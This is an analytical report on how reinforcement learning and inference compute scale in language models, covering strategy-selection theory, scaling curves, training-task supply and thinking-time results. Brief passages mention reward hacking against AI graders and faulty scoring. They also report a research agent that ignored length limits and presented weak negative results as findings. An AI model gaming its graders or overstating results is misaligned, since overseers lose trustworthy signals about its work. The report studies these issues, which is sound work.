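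In their mathematical model, RL raises the probability of every strategy that works on the training problems. These preferences then carry over to new problems, more strongly the more a new problem resembles the ones in training. Let $F$ be the set of strategies that training favours most for a new problem and $W$ the set that can actually solve it. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the base model chooses a strategy from a given set. If training runs to its limit, the chance of choosing a strategy that works becomes

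$$P = \frac{p_0(F \cap W)}{p_0(F)}$$

The trained model uses only the favoured strategies, in the same proportions as the base model did. If none of them can solve the new problem, $P$ is zero and the model has lost an ability. If a strategy that works is rare but favoured, its probability goes up.

Two invented tests show how this can raise or lower coverage. Assume that a model that chooses the right strategy always solves the problem. The first test has 100 problems, of which 80 need algebra and 20 need geometry. The base model chooses algebra 60% of the time and geometry 2% of the time, and after RL it chooses only algebra. In the second test, every puzzle needs a strategy that the base model uses once in 10,000 answers. RL keeps only this strategy and a few others, which together made up 5% of the base model's choices, so each becomes 20 times as likely.

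| Test | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@1,024 before RL | Pass@1,024 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra and geometry | 48.4% | 80% | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Puzzles with a rare strategy | 0.01% | 0.2% | 9.7% | 87% |

On the first test, the model becomes more reliable but solves a narrower range of problems, as in most of the mathematics results. On the second, it appears to gain an ability, as on BoxNet, although RL has added no new strategy in either case. Pass@N at large N depends mostly on problems that the model solves very rarely, so a small change in how often it uses a rare strategy can change the score a lot.

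The explanation reconciles the results, but it can't show that RL never creates a new strategy, because the mathematical model starts from a fixed list of strategies. The experiments were also small by the standards of the leading companies. The two models had 12 and 14 billion parameters. The main runs lasted 200 steps, or about 1.6 million answers, which is less than a third of the number used to train the much larger DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Leading companies have scaled up RL a great deal since then, and new strategies might appear only with longer training or with tasks where the model can act and see what happens.

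### Why reliability can be enough

Even if RL adds only reliability, reliability matters more on long tasks than on contest problems. If an agent must complete 100 steps in a row without a mistake and gets each step right 90% of the time, it finishes about one run in 38,000. If training raises its success rate to 99% per step, it finishes 37% of its runs.

In a Pass@1,024 test on this task, the original agent would have less than a 3% chance of succeeding even once, so most observers would say that the trained agent had learned to do something new. Yet the original agent could already do each of the trained agent's steps nine times out of ten. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, which makes the difference smaller, but improvements in reliability at each step still multiply over a long task.

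Reliability also matters because users rarely have a perfect checker to pick out the one right answer in 1,000 attempts. Pass@1 is therefore usually the more important measure for forecasting what AI will be able to do in practice. The base model's coverage matters more for forecasting how long the gains can last, because it gives a rough idea of how much is left for RL to make reliable.

### What training in mathematics does to other skills

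The same experiments give some support to the argument that gains don't spread to other kinds of task. Cheng and colleagues tested their models on programming, knowledge, planning and general skills as well as mathematics. RL on mathematics always improved mathematics, but its effects on the other tests were unpredictable. When Qwen and Gemma were trained on the same problems, their scores moved in opposite directions on many of those tests. Adding programming problems made Qwen better at programming but didn't improve everything else.

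The researchers also trained both models to imitate 40,000 worked solutions by a larger Qwen model. Gemma became worse at everything outside mathematics. Qwen also got worse on many tests, though it did better than the RL-trained versions on GPQA Diamond. Under the two-step model, imitation is riskier because it strengthens only the strategies in the examples, while RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems. Qwen probably declined less because the examples came from a model of the same family.

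A forecaster shouldn't assume that a model that has become much better at mathematics has also become better at planning. Epoch AI's finding that progress on WeirdML did not speed up is further reason for caution.

But developers don't have to rely on skills spreading on their own. If training on mathematics doesn't improve programming, they can add programming problems, as Cheng and colleagues did, or first train a specialist model for each field, as DeepSeek did. Cheng and colleagues also tested only tasks that developers know how to score. Their results show that gains spread unevenly among such tasks, but not how gains spread to tasks with no agreed way of scoring. How widely future gains extend may therefore depend less on whether skills spread than on how many kinds of work developers can turn into training tasks.

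### Work that is hard to score

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that tests with automatic scoring give a misleading picture of how close AI is to doing research by itself.

Their main evidence is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work as they would a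 conference submission. They had spent months on the same question, so they were well placed to see faults in the work. The agent couldn't look up the answer because nobody had published it.

The agent did all the programming and ran the experiments without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent proposed research directions much like those the human authors had chosen, and one paper got 3 out of 4 for originality, so a lack of ideas was not the main problem. But it soon gave up its best ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, then presented these weak negative results as findings. It dropped its most ambitious goals within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course after that, and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

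Some of these failures had little to do with scoring. For example, the agent ignored explicit limits on paper length, which a program could easily have checked. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by members of the team, reports that the researchers disagreed about whether the agent lacked creativity or had simply become stuck on its early conclusions. A reader commented that managing time and deciding when to change course may depend as much on the software around the model as on the model. The team had partly tested this by repeating one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and nearly all the same problems appeared.

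The experiment has limits. It covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. The project's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate. The poor quality of the papers probably matters more than these limits. However, stronger models have come out since, and the team had not yet published results for them.

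The experiment also tested models at only one point in time, so it can't show whether a gap is growing. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares 12 models from a three-year period on the same task, reproducing a piece of research. It reports steady partial progress long before any model could do the task well. The earliest attempts were so poor that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade. A task can therefore seem impossible to score partly because models are still bad at it, and a pass-or-fail score can hide years of improvement. However, this is only one task, and a model could improve steadily at open-ended work while improving even faster at mathematics.

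### What cheap checking has made possible

Mathematics shows how far AI can go when work is easy to check. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 through 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

In October, OpenAI published results from an unreleased model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. The results covered 90 problems from a list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that most of the results took a single prompt. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture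 about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

These results span several fields of mathematics, including algebra, geometry, probability and logic, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), an article from *The Economist*. Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples, which settle a question by showing one case where a general statement fails. djbinder found a similar share among AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, slightly lower than the share among human results over the past decade.

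Much of this success depends on being able to discard failures. OpenAI's model got results on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it was given. Alpöge's proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that a model can propose thousands of faulty arguments in such work because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. In a field without such a check, experts would have to find the good answers among the bad ones, and with a 9% success rate they might well decide it wasn't worth the trouble.

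However, only about 34% to 42% of OpenAI's results, depending on how they are counted, came with complete Lean proofs that a computer could check. By 10 October, mathematicians had found errors that led OpenAI to withdraw three proofs, none of which had a Lean version, and repair 14 others. Still, the model had got most of its arguments right without a complete computer check, so it had learned to do more than produce many guesses for a program to filter.

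The results also bear on whether AI needs new strategies to solve new problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite techniques, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as two problems could be. Better strategy selection could lead a model to use a known technique where nobody had thought to use it.

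This is only one example, and nobody outside the companies knows how much RL contributed to these models. But it suggests that being limited to making better use of existing strategies is not a severe restriction. Before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between seemingly unrelated areas. If such connections count as existing strategies applied to a new area, a model limited to its base model's strategies could still make major discoveries.

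OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models for these proofs, while the experiment behind the two rejected AI papers used publicly available ones, so the difference in results doesn't show that models are brilliant at mathematics and poor at research. People also did some of the open-ended work behind the proofs. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered Claude towards a version of the problem he already understood, and mathematicians had stated all of OpenAI's problems in advance. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that such ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

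### Between proofs and open-ended research

Many tasks fall between a proof, which a computer can check completely, and a research paper, which takes an expert days to judge. Programming is partly checkable because tests show whether a program runs correctly, but not whether the code is clear or fits the rest of a project. FrontierCode 2.0, which the company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades code changes by whether a project's maintainers would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison, so AI is already useful for work that takes more than passing tests, though far from reliable. This score can't be compared directly with Claude Fable 5's 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, because one test's problems may be harder than the other's.

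Some messy tasks also have a clear result. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A person had to step in once, after the agent lost track of some login details it had stored. The agent had to deal with real websites and procedures instead of a prepared test, but success was easy to check because the app would appear in the store.

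A clear score doesn't guarantee success, however. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report an experiment by Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. A computer could measure how much each method improved a model, yet the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human researchers' improvement. Lean can reject a bad step in a proof at once, but the agents had to train models to test each idea, and they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The cost of each check may therefore matter as much as whether a check exists.

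For work with no automatic score, developers can use another AI model as the grader. The agents that wrote the rejected research papers had AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the reviewers never recommended accepting a paper in dozens of rounds, and a grader that gives every attempt the same verdict provides GRPO with no training signal. A grader that could tell a bad paper from a slightly better one would solve that problem.

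The harder problem is reward hacking, which DeepSeek ran into when it used an AI scorer for helpfulness. Research papers would be an even harder case, because a model could learn to write papers that convince the grader without doing better research. The argument that gains are confined to checkable tasks would be much weaker if human experts who had no part in training a model this way also judged its work to be better.

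## Whether more reinforcement learning keeps paying

Ord's estimate that RL must grow 10,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in thinking time assumes that RL's returns follow a straight line on OpenAI's charts. Those charts come from one company, which may have changed other things between o1 and o3. Controlled experiments show the shape of the curve more clearly, because researchers train the same model for longer or change one part of the method at a time. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of this kind, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). It found that accuracy levels off well below 100%, at a ceiling that depends on the model and the method.

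### The S-curve

Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a collection of 53,000 mathematics problems. The team set 1,000 of the problems aside for testing and trained on the rest, so a longer run meant going over the same problems more times. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each test problem. The share of right answers followed the curve

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

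Here $R$ is the score after $C$ GPU-hours of RL, and $R_0$ is the score at the start. $A$ is the ceiling, the score that the curve approaches as compute increases. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from $R_0$ to $A$. The exponent $B$ sets how steep the curve is, and a larger $B$ means the model approaches its ceiling with less extra compute.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. An S-curve fitted to the first 50,000 had a ceiling of 64.5%, and the rest of the run followed the curve closely. The team also tried a power law, which researchers usually fit to pre-training, and on the same data its ceiling was 100%. Leaving out more of the early results lowered the power law's ceiling to 74% but didn't change the S-curve's.

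This test was easier than it sounds because, on the fitted curve, the model had already made 93% of its eventual gain after 50,000 hours, and the second 50,000 took it only to 98%. In the team's other main tests, which used shorter runs and a larger model, the predictions also began when the model had made about 90% of its gain. The S-curve therefore did well at predicting that a flattening run would stay flat, but the experiments provide much less evidence about whether anyone can predict the ceiling while scores are still rising quickly.

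### What raised the ceiling and what only saved time

Khatri and colleagues fitted separate curves to runs with different settings. The table gives some of the results. Repeated runs of the standard method gave ceilings that differed by up to about two points, so smaller differences between settings mean little.

| Run | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 61.0% | 2,542 |
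| 32 answers per problem instead of 16 | 59.5% | 2,936 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Batches of 2,048 instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 |

Longer answers and larger batches raised the maximum score but slowed early progress. After 5,000 hours, the standard run had made about 79% of its eventual gain, while the run with longer answers had made only 18%. A developer who compared them at that point would probably have dropped the better method. The larger model had a clearer advantage, since it passed the smaller one's best score with a sixth of the RL compute.

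Some technical choices also changed the ceiling when the team tested them on a simple starting method. During training, one program writes the model's answers and another adjusts its parameters, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Changing the formula that limits the size of each update also raised it substantially. Other choices, such as how to average the results within a batch, how to scale the advantages and whether to penalise long answers, mostly affected speed.

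The team then combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL and tested versions that each reversed one of those choices. Nearly all of these versions reached about the same ceiling, including the one with less precise arithmetic, so the gains from the separate improvements overlap. Much of the apparent rise in the ceiling from better algorithms may come from removing faults, and a developer can remove each fault only once. But the precise arithmetic did help the larger model, so a change that makes no difference at one scale may matter at another.

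More training can also make a model worse. A version of DeepSeek's GRPO method became unstable after about 6,000 hours, as more and more answers hit the length limit before they were finished. In the team's standard batches, training usually broke down once 10–15% of answers were cut off.

### Why results from the middle of a run can't settle the argument

An S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis imply very different futures, but for a long stretch they are almost the same. Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with $B = 1$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}000$ GPU-hours. At the midpoint, the S-curve's slope is

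$$\frac{(A-R_0)\,B\,\ln 10}{4} = \frac{0.4 \times 1 \times 2.303}{4} \approx 0.23$$

or 23 points for each tenfold increase in compute. A log-linear forecast with the same slope passes through the same midpoint and never bends.

| GPU-hours | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 29% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 30,000 | 50% | 51% |
| 100,000 | 56% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 86% |

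From 3,000 to 30,000 hours, the two forecasts differ by at most about 1.5 points. A score on the AIME, which has only 30 problems a year, can easily move that much by chance, so someone with results from this range could reasonably draw either curve. From 30,000 hours, the S-curve implies that ten times more RL will add about 9 points and the next tenfold increase only about 1. The straight line implies 23 points for each tenfold increase, until the score nears 100%.

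### What happened when training continued

Cheng and colleagues tried this comparison on real runs. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of RL on their Qwen model, then trained to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. Over those first steps, the two curves were often almost impossible to tell apart. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The model that also trained on programming problems levelled off, and the S-curve predicted its average score better than the straight line, which increasingly overestimated it.

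Neither curve was reliable on every test. Predictions were good for mathematics but less reliable for programming and planning, where scores fluctuated more during training. Averages over five tests were smoother than the individual results, so a smooth average can hide a poor forecast for any one skill.

The fitted ceilings were even less reliable. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the S-curve's ceiling for the model trained on both subjects was 48.5% when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured the same training run in steps. For the model trained only on mathematics, the fitted ceiling on the same test was 100% and the halfway point was at more than a million GPU-hours, though the run used only a few thousand. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading such numbers as limits on performance. Their mathematical model of how RL shifts a model between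 strategies also produces both curve shapes as approximations over a short range, so a good fit to either is weak evidence about what happens later.

Large companies have published little evidence on whether more RL keeps improving their models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on its training problems rose log-linearly with the number of RL steps, measured both by single attempts and by at least one success in 16 attempts. Accuracy on held-out problems also rose smoothly. This is some of the best public evidence that RL was still steadily improving a large company's model in 2026. However, later steps take more compute if answers get longer, so accuracy may have risen more slowly with compute than with steps.

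Meta also penalised the model for thinking too long. On the AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by writing more, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again to reach higher scores. A penalty like this could delay the flattening of the curve by limiting the compute each step uses.

### Larger models and repeated problems

A third kind of curve comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They used RL to train 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Instead of the score, they modelled the share of test problems that a model gets wrong, $L$:

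$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

where $C$ is compute, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $E(N)$ sets the starting level for a model of that size. The learning efficiency $k$ determines how quickly mistakes disappear. If $k$ is 0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 21% of the remaining mistakes. A model that gets 60% of problems wrong would go to 48%, then 38%, then 30%. Its gains shrink from 12 points to 10 and then 8, which is slower than a straight line but much better than an S-curve near its ceiling.

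Larger models learned more from the same compute, but the benefit of size began to fade beyond 32 billion parameters. In the formula, learning efficiency $k$ has an upper limit of $K_{\max}$ and reaches half of it when a model has $N_0$ parameters. For the same compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first, because each step used less compute and it could take more steps. Tan and colleagues fitted the formula to the smaller models and predicted the learning efficiency of the largest one quite accurately. The same kind of curve also fitted Llama 3 models, which scored lower than Qwen models of similar size.

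This curve has no ceiling below 100%, which seems to contradict the ScaleRL results, but the two studies covered different parts of training. Tan's team mostly measured the period when scores were rising fast, and Khatri's team had got misleading results when they fitted a power law to the same kind of data. The Qwen2.5 results are good evidence that larger models gain more from RL, but the runs may have been too short to reach a ceiling.

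The most practical finding was that a developer with few good problems can reuse them many times, though not indefinitely. The researchers kept the total amount of training fixed and gave a 7-billion-parameter model smaller and smaller sets of problems, repeated more often. Using each problem up to 25 times did no noticeable harm. At 100 times, the model began to overfit, learning the particular problems and doing worse on new ones.

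### Why a ceiling on one set of problems isn't a ceiling on progress

Khatri and colleagues state that their formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data, but companies change both all the time. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues shows how much a small change can matter. For the model trained only on mathematics, the ceiling estimated from the S-curve was 36% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest. When they added 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems, the new model had already scored 46% by step 200.

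A better base model can also raise both the performance reached with a given amount of RL and the gain from adding more. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* trained small models on human chess games, then used RL on chess puzzles. The better a model predicted human moves before RL, the higher it scored after a given amount of RL. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The paper found the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics.

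In the chess experiments, the slope rose with the logarithm of the amount of pre-training data, so each further increase took several times as much data. Better pre-training methods can reduce the compute needed. Meta says its new methods match the capability of its earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute.

New tasks may also explain why OpenAI's curve rose steadily over such a large increase in compute, since a wide range of tasks could produce many S-curves that begin at different times. In the standard ScaleRL run, the fitted curve goes from 50% to 99% of its total gain with about an 11-fold increase in compute. OpenAI's curve, however, was still rising at o3, which used 10,000 times as much RL compute as the early version of o1 where the curve starts.

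Suppose there are four equally large groups of tasks, and the model's score on each rises from 20% to 60% along a curve about as steep as ScaleRL's. The groups reach the midpoint of that rise at 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 GPU-hours. The model's average score is then about 30% after 3,000 GPU-hours, 40% after 30,000 and 50% after 300,000. The average rises in almost a straight line, by 10 points for each tenfold increase in GPU-hours, even though each group levels off at 60%. The line ends once the model has learned the hardest group, unless the developer adds harder tasks that the model can still learn from. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether this is what happened, but it would make the S-curves consistent with the long straight line.

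The choice of measure matters too, because a percentage score has to flatten as it nears 100%. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained much smaller AI systems to play two video games. The average game score was hard to predict at larger scales. They also compared the systems in pairs on the same set of games, counted which one scored higher, and converted the counts into Elo ratings like those used in chess. The ratings rose by a constant 241 points per tenfold increase in training compute in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, a system with ten times the training compute of another would beat it about four times in five. The trend held up to 100 times the compute used to fit it.

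Game-playing systems learn from scratch and are very different from language models, so this isn't a forecast for reasoning models. Zheng and colleagues doubt that such laws exist for every RL task, because in one game the best model size shrank for a stretch as compute grew. Still, steady improvement can look like saturation on a measure with a fixed maximum.

### Where new training tasks come from

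If progress depends on new tasks, their supply could become the real limit. The difficulty begins with GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. With 16 attempts and a success rate $p$, the chance of such a wasted group is

$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$$

This is practically zero when $p$ is 50%, about 19% when $p$ is 90%, and 85% when $p$ is 99% or 1%. As a model improves, problems that were once very useful for training become a waste of compute. ScaleRL permanently drops any problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time. *SCALER* (2026), which proposes a way to generate new problems during training, argues that this shrinking supply of useful feedback often limits RL more than the training algorithm does.

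More attempts can make very hard problems useful for training. If a model succeeds once in 100 tries, 16 attempts include a success only 15% of the time, while 512 attempts include one more than 99% of the time. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied how many attempts to make at each problem, using about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments. It comes from a different group than the comparison of the two curves. More attempts per problem helped as the compute budget grew, but going beyond 512, up to 2,048, brought no further gain. *IsoCompute Playbook* concludes that this is to be expected when the base model and the set of problems stay the same.

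Mathematics problems are fairly easy to collect, but tasks for agents are much harder because each one needs an environment. An environment consists of a computer set up with the right files and programs, instructions, and tests that check whether the agent succeeded. In January, *Endless Terminals* (2026) reported that existing collections of command-line tasks had hundreds at most, and that making them by hand was expensive. By July, *SETA* (2026) had used automatic methods to build more than 4,500 such environments, the largest open collection at the time.

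The supply of problems has grown rapidly but is still small. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used about 330,000 problems, counting each repetition separately. If a problem is good for about 25 uses, as the Qwen2.5 results suggest, a run of that size needs more than 13,000 different problems. This estimate is rough because the limit on reuse comes from one small model doing mathematics. The large companies also have private collections whose size they don't disclose.

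Variety matters as well as quantity. *ReSyn* (2026) found that training on more kinds of reasoning puzzle gave much better results even when the total number of puzzles stayed the same. *CUA-Gym* (2026) tested the same idea on agents that use ordinary computer programs. One model learned from 3,000 recorded runs in 10 environments, another from 3,000 in 80, and a third from 6,000 in the same 80. Adding environments and adding recordings both helped. The models learned by imitating a stronger model, because repeating the comparison with RL would have cost too much. The result therefore supports variety in training data generally, but is only indirect evidence about RL.

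AI models can now make many of these tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes how the developers build practice environments from real files and imitation software. Agents explore each environment and write tasks and scoring criteria for it. This could relieve the shortage, and better models may well write better tasks.

But when tasks are produced automatically, the hard part becomes scoring the model's work. A test can check too little and reward bad work, or check too narrowly and reject good work. Before and during training, Xiaomi's developers review tasks for both faults, examine sample attempts and try to cheat the scoring. Many tasks with faulty scoring could be worse than a few good ones, because a model trained on the faulty tasks would get better at reward hacking. Producing more tasks does little to solve this problem in subjects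 without a reliable automatic check.

### How far the experiments are from the largest training runs

The longest ScaleRL run used about 100,000 chip-hours, roughly the same as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run, but on newer chips. That was exceptionally large for published research in 2025 but small for a leading company. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, which can provide 100,000 chip-hours in half an hour.

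The other studies are even smaller. The chess experiments used at most about 10²⁰ operations for RL, while Epoch AI estimated 6 × 10²³ for DeepSeek-R1. If RL took half of Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, it used roughly 400 times as many as R1's RL and more than two million times as many as the largest chess run.

The training also differs in its tasks and answer lengths. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single RL stage in which Nvidia trained one model on about fifteen kinds of task, including office work, software engineering, web search, mathematics and safety. The model's answers could be up to 64,000 tokens long. Most ScaleRL runs used only mathematics and answers of up to 14,000 tokens, and the ScaleRL team left tasks that involve many steps and tools for future work.

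The language-model studies tested their curves over a two- or threefold increase in compute, but a forecast for the leading companies would have to extend those curves over an increase of hundreds or thousands of times. The specific ceilings are therefore of little use for predicting the next Claude or GPT model. Even at that scale, though, gains from RL on a fixed set of problems will probably level off sooner than a straight line implies. A forecaster who expects RL to keep producing gains is therefore assuming that companies will keep finding harder tasks that can be scored reliably, and will have base models good enough to learn from them.

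## Whether more thinking time keeps paying, and at what cost

A developer can also get better results from a model without more RL by using more computation on each question. Snell and colleagues studied how best to allocate this computation in 2024 and found that the benefit depends on how hard the question is. According to figures in Digital Matters' *When More Tokens Make AI Output Worse* (2026), well-allocated thinking time let a small model beat one fourteen times larger by up to 28% on easy and medium questions, but the small model lost by 37% on harder ones. As of 2026, the best models can use far more thinking time than in 2024, but their gains still vary greatly by type of task.

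### Longer reasoning

Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how reasoning models cope as a problem gets bigger. The models were small ones that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and the problems were arithmetic and algorithmic puzzles of adjustable size. The chance of a right answer fell roughly exponentially:

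$$p(n) \approx e^{-n/s}$$

where $n$ is the size of the problem and $s$ is a constant for each model. A model that solves half the problems of size 10 would solve a quarter at size 20 and about 6% at size 40. Larger models had a larger $s$, but it grew more slowly than the number of parameters. Answers also got longer as a power of the problem's size, and larger models needed about as many tokens as smaller ones.

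Longer reasoning can even reduce accuracy. Gema and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, such as counting questions padded with irrelevant details. On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy reportedly peaks at about 16,000 tokens of reasoning per model call. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used that limit for their own tests in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.

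The point at which extra thinking stops helping depends partly on training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could make use of only as much compute per task as they had used in training. Some newer models keep improving well past that amount, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. Let $N$ be the most compute per task that a model regularly used in training, and let $f$ be the curve that its scores follow up to $N$. Beyond $N$, the score at compute $C$ is

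$$f(N) + p\,[f(C) - f(N)]$$

where $p$ is the share of the expected gain that the model still gets. Suppose a model trained with up to 100,000 tokens per task gains 10 points from each tenfold increase. If $p$ is 0.5, going to a million tokens adds 5 points instead of 10.

Tillman thinks companies began to master this only in the past year, and perhaps only in fields such as mathematics and computer security, where a model can recognise partial progress. Outsiders can't measure $p$ because companies don't publish how much compute their models use per task in training. If $p$ is rising, thinking time could contribute more to progress in 2027 than we would expect from o1's early results.

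### Why many attempts need a checker

Brown and colleagues (2024), as quoted in METR (2026), found that the share of problems solved by at least one of N attempts (pass@N) often rose log-linearly with the number of attempts over a 10,000-fold range. But where no program could check the answers, using voting or trained scoring models to choose among them brought little further improvement after several hundred attempts.

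Extra attempts help more when a checker can identify the right answer than when the answer is chosen by vote. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, with the rest scattered. With ten attempts and a perfect checker, the user gets the right answer 97% of the time. A vote among 100 attempts gets it only about 11% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt, and a vote among 1,000 almost never gets it. Across a benchmark, voting levels off at the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is right, while Pass@N, the share answered correctly at least once in N attempts, keeps rising until it includes every question the model can ever solve.

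Most real checkers make mistakes, which limits them in a different way. Let $p$ now be the chance that an attempt is right and $f$ the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one. If the checker accepts every right answer and the user takes the first answer it accepts, the chance that this answer is right is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

Making more attempts doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. With a checker that wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, an accepted answer is right 98% of the time when the model succeeds in 30% of attempts, 50% of the time when it succeeds in 1%, and only 9% of the time when it succeeds in 0.1%. Harder questions therefore need a more accurate checker. Lean almost never accepts a false proof, so mathematicians can use it to search for very rare successes. An AI model that grades essays or business plans would make far too many mistakes for that.

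Even with a good checker, solving more problems can take so many attempts that it becomes expensive. METR's review cites figures for AlphaCode, an early programming system from Google DeepMind. AlphaCode solved almost no problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million, so roughly doubling the share solved took a thousand times as many attempts.

McFadyen and colleagues tested the value of feedback. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 5 million and 30 million tokens per run and let them submit up to 999 answers to each task. In half the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other half they told it only that its answer had been saved. Repeated submission raised scores on all five main benchmarks. Knowing whether an answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools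 to test their ideas, and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks.

A user who doesn't already know the answer to an exam question can't give this kind of feedback, so scores with feedback overstate what the models would achieve in ordinary use. The best way to divide a budget also varied by task. Separate attempts worked best for questions a model answers directly, and worst for tasks in which it changes files or runs programs and has to build on its earlier steps.

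### Long agent runs

Some of the best evidence on long runs comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers usually allowed. Older models gained less from the extra tokens. Each doubling of the token budget raised scores by about the same number of points. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the agents succeeded only when they had 10 million to 50 million tokens.

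By July, AISI had results from more fields. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on two software tests, and a similar increase raised it by about 22% on mathematics and academic questions. But on HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against doctors' criteria, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak.

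Longer tasks also need more tokens just to complete. For each of 289 software and security tasks, AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens and found that this minimum rose with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. These examples suggest that token use grows faster than human time, although AISI describes the relationship as roughly proportional. In one simulated attack on a computer network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

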